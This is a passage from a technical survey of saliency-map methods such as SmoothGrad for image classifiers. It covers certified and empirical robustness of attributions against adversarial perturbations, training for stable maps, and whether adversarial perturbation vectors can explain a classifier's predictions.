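Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b) ≥ 2ε/σ

With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.03, a feature with a share of 0.7 stays above every feature whose share is below about 0.59.

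This leads to a guarantee for the whole ranking. At least 80 of the top 100 features will remain in the top 100 if the 80th feature is certain to stay above the 120th. If fewer than 80 stayed, at least 21 others would have entered, and at least one of them would have come from below rank 120 and overtaken one of the original top 80.

In practice the shares are estimates, so the guarantee has to allow for sampling error in every feature at once. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with 50 noisy copies, the allowance at 95% confidence is ±0.395, so the method could separate two features only if their shares differed by at least 0.79. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the allowance to ±0.031.

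Even with that many copies, they could guarantee essentially nothing for the closest equivalents of SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which average absolute or squared gradients after scaling the largest to 1. This is probably because the scaling leaves most values near zero, where they differ by less than the sampling error. Replacing the top features with 1 spreads the values out and also discards the signs that an attack would need.

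The guarantee was meaningful for ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, but the perturbation budget was very small, an L2 length of 0.03. That is enough to change only 58 of an image's 150,528 values by one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The smallest L-infinity budget in Wang and colleagues' tests allows an L2 length of up to about 3, which is 100 times larger.

Levine and colleagues also attacked the maps directly with larger perturbations on 144 CIFAR-10 images. A slightly relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad was clearly more stable than SmoothGrad and about as stable as SmoothGrad-Squared.

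### A guarantee from overlapping noise

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, bound the cosine between the maps before and after an attack. They draw the noise uniformly from a ball of radius r, so the smoothed map is the average of the original maps over a ball around x. Moving x moves the ball, and the average changes only because of the parts of the two balls that do not overlap. If no individual map is longer than M, the smoothed map h shifts by at most

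A = M · V_U / V_S

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two. From this they derive a minimum cosine of ‖h‖₂/√(‖h‖₂² + A²).

They computed it for smoothed Integrated Gradients, not for SmoothGrad. With an L2 budget of 0.5 and an ordinarily trained network, the minimum rose from 0.30 to 0.51 on MNIST as the radius grew from 0.5 to 3.5, and from 0.26 to 0.30 on ImageNet. They ran 200,000 attacks on MNIST for each combination of settings, and none pushed the cosine below the minimum.

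The limit on the shift does not by itself justify the formula, because the formula gives the cosine for a shift perpendicular to h, and a shift that also shortens the map can turn it further. If h = (1, 0) and A = 0.8, the formula gives 0.78, but a shift of (−0.64, 0.48) produces (0.36, 0.48), whose cosine with h is 0.6. If A exceeds the length of h, a shift could reverse the map. A is this large whenever the formula gives less than 0.71, as it does for every value they report, so the figures would need a further argument to count as guarantees.

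The balls also barely overlap in high dimensions. With a budget of 0.5 and a radius of 3.5, the overlap is about 5% for MNIST and practically zero for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With no overlap, A is 2M, the most by which any two maps of length M can differ. For the larger image, a radius of 3.5 corresponds to Gaussian noise with σ of only about 0.009. The radius would have to be about 144 for half of each ball to overlap.

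Their attack tests on CIFAR-10 also used very little noise, with a radius of 0.5. For an ordinary network's gradient, smoothing raised the share of top-ranked pixels that stayed top-ranked after the attack from 34% to 39%. For a network trained to have stable maps, the share was 84% with or without smoothing.

### Attacks that the guarantees do not cover

All these guarantees assume an additive attack, which adds a separate number to each pixel and keeps the total change within a limit. Other attacks alter the image differently, for example by moving or warping it. In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) evaluated methods that smooth either the map or the network. The smoothed maps resisted mainly additive attacks, and attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate them. Depending on the setting, the smoothed maps were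 better or worse than the raw gradient.

This does not contradict the theorems, since a change that people barely notice can be very large in L2 distance. Shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel reverses every value. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, that is an L2 distance of 388, far beyond the range where the bounds are useful. However, if the image moves, a correct map should move with it, so part of the change in the map may be legitimate.

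A newer attack shows that an attacker may not need access to the network's gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, use only the model's predictions and its explanations. For a picture of a dog that the model considers most similar to a cat, the attack has three steps:

1. Find the cat picture that the model classifies most confidently.
2. Compute its map and select the pixel values with the highest positive scores.
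3. Blend those values into the dog picture at the same positions, with a weight of 3% to 15%.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and a transformer, this perturbation changed the maps much more than Gaussian noise did and had little effect on the predictions. Pesce and colleagues tested raw saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares the input with a set of baseline images. They did not test SmoothGrad. The perturbation is additive, so the Lipschitz bound applies in principle, but the perturbation may be too large for the bound to be useful. Changing only a tenth of the values in an ImageNet image by 0.01 gives an L2 length of 1.2.

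### Training networks to have stable maps

Since curvature makes a map easy to change, another defence is to train a network that has less of it. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, equal to the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian from Singla and colleagues' formula. They compared this with adversarial training and with IG-NORM, an earlier method that penalises changes in Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, the areas for the top-k attack were:

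| Training | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Training for low curvature helped more than smoothing the map of an ordinary network, and doing both helped more than either alone. IG-NORM gave by far the most stable maps, but its network reached only 49.5% accuracy, compared with 81% and 83% for the other two methods.

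Dombrowski and colleagues penalise the Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian. Computing the norm directly would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its square by drawing a random vector v with independent standard normal entries and computing ‖Hv‖₂². The average of ‖Hv‖₂² equals the squared norm, and each estimate needs only two backward passes. They also showed that smaller weights and smoother activation functions lower an upper bound on the Hessian. Combining these two changes with the penalty made CIFAR-10 maps the most stable, though they tested this with random noise and not with an attack.

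A larger learning rate may achieve much of this without extra computation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that large steps lead training to solutions with low curvature in the weights, which also lowers curvature in the input. They measured the largest change an attack could find in the map's direction, minus a penalty for changing the log-probabilities. For a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a larger learning rate lowered this score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. An explicit gradient penalty did about as well but took roughly four times as long to train. The stability of smoothed maps usually rose and fell with that of the unsmoothed ones.

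One comparison shows why stability is not enough. Replacing the ReLU units with smoother ones after training lowered the score to 0.00, so the maps were perfectly stable, but this was because the network no longer worked. Its accuracy had fallen to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Adversarial training protects predictions, but its effect on maps is less consistent. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of two MNIST networks and measured what share of the top quarter of pixels stayed there. It was 58.5% for the adversarially trained network and 57.3% for the ordinary one. Training on perturbations that targeted the map raised the share above 80%.

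*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable under random noise, but worsened a score that divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. The logits of an adversarially trained network tend to change less, so the score could rise even if the map did not become less stable. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps improved the score, but on CIFAR-10 only from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary network. The researchers tested raw gradients and Integrated Gradients, but not SmoothGrad, and did not attack the maps. In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the network with blurring easiest to understand, 27% preferred those from adversarial training alone, and 15% those from ordinary training.

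## Whether a vector that fools a model can explain it

A stable map can still be a poor explanation, and so can a map that exactly matches an attack's perturbation. The argument that such a vector explains a prediction has two premises:

1. The vector shows which small changes to the input move the score most.
2. An explanation should show what the model relies on.

The conclusion that the vector explains the prediction follows only if the features with the largest effect per small change are also the ones the model relies on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli called this "assumption (A)" in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) and noted that SmoothGrad and many other methods depend on some version of it.

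### From the score to the prediction

The first premise is true almost by definition for small L2 steps if the vector keeps its signs and, for SmoothGrad, if the score is smoothed. But people usually want to know why the model made a prediction, and a class's score can change a lot without changing the prediction.

Where the decision boundary is smooth, the shortest L2 perturbation that changes a prediction is parallel to the boundary's normal vector. In the two-feature classifier from the first section, the boundary is the line 3x₁ = 4x₂, and the shortest perturbation from (1, 0.5) to it is (−0.12, 0.16). This perturbation is parallel to the loss gradient, but the gradient of A's logit is 27 degrees away from the normal.

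In a deep ReLU network, even the loss gradient may not be normal to any real boundary. The linear function that the network computes at x holds only in the region around x, and extending it can produce a boundary where the network has none. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* bounds the error when the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance. The gradient at x then differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point.

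The paper also proposes using the gradient at the nearest boundary point as the explanation. Finding that point exactly is NP-hard, so the researchers ran several attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance between the gradients at the image and at this point was 59.96 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it was 8.48 for the ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones.

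These distances may exaggerate the improvement in direction, because adversarial training tends to shorten gradients and the researchers cannot have rescaled them to length 1 (two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2). They also used the gradient of one class's logit, which need not be perpendicular to the boundary. In ordinary networks, maps closer to the boundary gradient tended to score better on two measures of how well they located the object (correlations of 0.40 and 0.46), but not on two others (−0.19 and 0.07).

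### Sensitivity and contribution

"What the model relies on" can mean at least two things. A feature's sensitivity, which a gradient measures, is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes slightly. Its contribution is the part of the score due to its current value, compared with a reference value such as 0.

| Function and input | Feature | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
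| 5x₁ + x₂ at (0, 3) | x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| | x₂ | 1 | 3 |
| min(x₁, 1) + 0.1x₂ at (3, 1) | x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| | x₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the linear model, an attacker would do best to change x₁, although the whole score comes from x₂. In the second function, x₁ is saturated, so small changes to it don't affect the score and the gradient with respect to it is zero. But setting x₁ to 0 would lower the score from 1.1 to 0.1.

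SmoothGrad can detect a saturated feature if the noise reaches the bend at x₁ = 1. With σ = 1 it gives x₁ a value of 0.023, below the 0.1 for x₂, and with σ = 2 it gives x₁ a value of 0.159. Smoothing makes no difference in the linear model.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contributions in the linear model. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proved a related formula for ReLU networks:

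f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

where f is a logit and the bₖ are the biases, the constants that the network adds in its layers. The formula is exact, but it does not always give credit to the right feature. The function min(x₁, 1) equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁), which is a small ReLU network. At x₁ = 3 its only unit is inactive, so the formula credits x₁ with 0 and the output bias with 1.

A further objection is that the gradient may have little to do with how well a network classifies. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of standard classifiers can be changed arbitrarily without affecting the loss or accuracy. For example, adding 10x₁ to both logits of the two-feature classifier changes the gradient of A's logit from (2, −1) to (12, −1). Every probability stays the same because softmax depends only on the difference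 between the logits.

This example is a problem for logit maps but not for the vector in a loss-based attack, since the loss gradient does not change. Other alterations could change the loss gradient without changing accuracy or average loss, which depend only on the network's outputs at the test images, not on its slope there. The new gradient would then correctly describe the altered network's sensitivity.

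The argument therefore holds when we ask which small change would alter the score, but not when we ask which features produced it.

### Signals from other images

Shah and colleagues tested assumption (A) on real images by training one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. They then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the gradient ranks useful pixels higher.

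The results for ordinary networks depended on the dataset. The difference was positive for a small network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but on Fashion-MNIST the gradient often did no better than a random ranking. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the networks kept less than 40% of the pixels. Adversarially trained networks gave mostly positive differences on all four datasets, and training with larger budgets increased them.

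Like ROAR, this test measures which pixels a new network can learn from. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the relevant pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

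Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the networks' gradients highlighted both blocks. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images, and called this "feature leakage".

They proved that leakage occurs for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data. The signal appears in one of several possible positions, and the gradient is equally large at all of them. A linear function shows why this can happen. If f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ and the input is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), only the third feature contributes to the output, but all five derivatives are 1, with or without averaging.

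The leakage is useful to an attacker because the four empty positions matter to the attack, even though they contributed nothing to the original score. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, lowering all five features brings the score from 1 to 0, while lowering only the third brings it to 0.8.

The example also suggests why adversarial training helps. Suppose a network sets values between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero at each position and shrinks larger ones toward zero by 0.35. Its score stays positive after any attack with a budget of 0.35, and its gradient at the same input is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which marks only the real signal. In the researchers' experiment, a network trained against attacks of this size did highlight the correct position. SmoothGrad would bring the leakage back if it added too much noise. With σ = 0.5, it gives 0.91 at the signal and 0.48 at each empty position for the network described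 here.

### Patterns people do not see

People often object to using attack vectors as explanations because, for ordinary networks, these vectors look like noise. If a perturbation changes the network's classification from "dog" to "cat" but has no catlike features, it seems to reveal a malfunction rather than a reason for the classification.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, replied that the noise contains patterns that really do predict the class. To test this, they built a training set in which only such patterns could help:

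1. Take a training image and choose a target class.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class, although it still looks like the original.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
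| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The last row is the strictest test because every perturbed dog might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible objects would misclassify normal images. The new network must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

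This supports the link between sensitivity and reliance, because the directions that fool an ordinary network include patterns that help it classify normal images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts this interpretation and argues that people may fail to recognise such patterns because human perception is limited. It also cites an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested.

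However, the retraining experiment shows only that thousands of perturbations together carry information about the classes, not that a single perturbation identifies what the network relied on for one image. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit predictive patterns and cannot be used to train a good classifier, so a vector that fools a network may not reflect a predictive pattern.

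Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of an ordinary network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They argue that methods that make explanations more readable, such as SmoothGrad, hide patterns the network uses. This is plausible at 20% noise, but lower noise levels may keep some of these patterns. Averaging over less noise made attacks transfer better between networks, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to predictive patterns that different networks share.

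In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation of the noisy appearance. They start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap. An attacker can then activate one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones. If a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, raising each of those by 0.05 activates "cat" by 0.5. The overlaps matter little for normal images, in which few features are active at once.

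On this account, the attack vector correctly describes the network's sensitivity, but much of what it marks is interference that contributes little to ordinary predictions. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. For ResNet-18 they had only indirect evidence. A sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a network's internal activity from a few features at a time, made smaller errors on more robust networks. They could not change the overlap directly in a real network, so it is unclear how much of a real network's vulnerability the overlap explains. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the interfering features may be useful for classification.

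### Recognisable gradients in robust networks

The objection is weaker for networks that resist attacks, because their gradients often resemble the objects in the image. Etmann and colleagues proved a simple version of this for linear classifiers. If the sign of w·x determines the class, then the distance from x to the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. For images of a given length, the classifier is therefore more robust at x exactly when its gradient is better aligned with x. For the image (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a distance of 3, while weights proportional to (3, 4) give 5, the maximum.

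A bias b weakens the link, because alignment then only has to be at least the robustness minus |b|/‖w‖. Etmann and colleagues derived a similar bound for ReLU networks, using a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. They trained networks of varying robustness by penalising the loss gradient. Typical alignment rose with robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

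A gradient can align with the image without being a good explanation, as they point out. Like multiplying the gradient by the input, measuring alignment ignores pixels with the value 0, which add nothing to w·x, and depends on how the pixel values are encoded. A linear classifier also has the same gradient for every image, so its map cannot show what is special about a particular image.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found recognisable gradients in noise-smoothed networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, then repeatedly changed an image along the gradient of a target class's logit, averaged over 20 noisy copies, which is a SmoothGrad vector. With σ = 0.5 and an L2 budget of 40, the image took on visible features of the target class. A similar attack on an ordinary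 network, using the raw gradient, produced only grain. At higher noise levels the attack on the smoothed network tended to produce one coherent object, and at lower levels it produced fragments scattered across the image.

This is the clearest case of a smoothed gradient that both fools a classifier and shows something meaningful. But the perturbation budget is very large, so the changes are easily visible. Kaur and colleagues also trained their network on noisy images, so comparing it with an ordinary network does not isolate the effect of averaging. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for their result, finding that training with Gaussian noise includes an implicit objective that aligns gradients.

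In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed a common explanation for these results and for SmoothGrad's sharper pictures. They assumed that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of all images. They proved that, for very small noise, a network's gradient lies mostly along this surface exactly when the network is much less sensitive to noise that moves the image off the surface than to noise along it. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the surface runs along the first axis, the second component accounts for 16/25 of the gradient's squared length. Noise in that direction, off the surface, causes the same share of the average squared change in the score.

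They also proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier mark only the parts of an image that carry information about its class. They hypothesise that people recognise gradients that do this. In their experiments, networks with gradient penalties, noise smoothing or adversarial training were less sensitive off the surface, but too much robustness made both the gradients and the accuracy worse.

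However, the proof concerns an ideal classifier, and an explanation has to describe the actual one. If an ordinary network responds to patterns people cannot see, a recognisable map of it may be less faithful than an unrecognisable one.

The connection between robustness and recognisable gradients also works in the other direction. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have such gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust. Later work has extended these findings:

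- *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) studies networks whose output can change by no more than the distance the input moves. Their gradients give the direction for an adversarial image and also produce saliency maps that focus more on the relevant parts of the picture.
- *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a cost to privacy. Robust networks leak more to attacks that reconstruct training data, possibly because their gradients concentrate on meaningful directions.
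- Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, find that even the most robust networks still differ greatly from human perception.

Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of a class's log-probability until the network was at least 90% confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied along fewer dimensions tended to be more robust. But only a few classes, in the most robust networks with the fewest dimensions, produced images that began to match human perception. A recognisable gradient at a photograph therefore does not mean that the network would reject meaningless images elsewhere.

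### Explanations read off an attack's behavior

Another approach runs an attack and uses its result as the explanation. In 2021, Rahnama and Tseng, in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that someone who can fool a model must know what it is thinking. Their method, AXAI, has four steps:

1. Attack the image using PGD with an L2 budget, and subtract the original image from the result.
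2. Keep the pixel changes in the lowest 15% and the highest 15%.
3. Divide the image into segments of similar pixels, and calculate what share of each segment the kept changes cover.
4. Highlight the segments with the highest shares.

To justify the 15% threshold, they restricted the attack to different groups of pixels. Changing only the outer 30% lowered accuracy to 16% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and 7% for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Changing only the middle 70% left it at 78% and 88%. Some of the CIFAR-10 results are puzzling, since accuracy was higher after attacking the middle 90% (50%) than after attacking the middle 80% (26%).

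The test confirms that the most heavily changed pixels move the score most, as expected from an attack that follows the gradient, but it does not show that those pixels produced the original prediction. A successful attack also does not require much knowledge of the model, since transfer attacks can fool networks the attacker has never inspected. AXAI's final map also discards the sign and size of each change, so it does not contain the vector that fooled the network.

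### The logical link between explanations and counterexamples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) takes a logical approach that needs no gradients. It defines an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever values the other features take, and a counterexample as a set that guarantees a different prediction. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that dropping any value would lose the guarantee.

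Their example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. Two explanations guarantee the prediction "will wait", and three counterexamples rule it out. Each cell of the table names the feature on which the two conflict:

| Counterexample | Partly full, wait of at most 60 minutes | Weekend, not the top price, wait of at most 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of over 60 minutes | Wait | Wait |
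| Not the weekend, not partly full | Fullness | Weekend |
| Not partly full, top price | Fullness | Price |

No cell is empty, and they proved that this is always so. If an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict, some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions. All the explanations can therefore be derived from all the counterexamples, by finding the minimal sets of values that conflict with every counterexample, and the counterexamples can be derived from the explanations in the same way. To get an adversarial example for a particular input, one chooses the nearest counterexample and changes only the features that conflict with it.

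Here the explanation and the attack are different things, but each determines the other. This helps with saturation, where a gradient can fail. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish handwritten fives from sixes in black-and-white images. They examined a patch of 20 pixels in one five while holding the rest of the image fixed. Any one black pixel in the patch guaranteed a prediction of "5", and the only counterexample had all 20 white. If two or more are black, changing any single pixel doesn't change the prediction, so testing one pixel at a time would find none of them important.

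These guarantees require far more computation than a gradient. The steps of the algorithm are NP-hard, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) notes that, until recently, logical tools could explain only networks with a few tens of activation units, and that newer work revisits the connection with adversarial examples.
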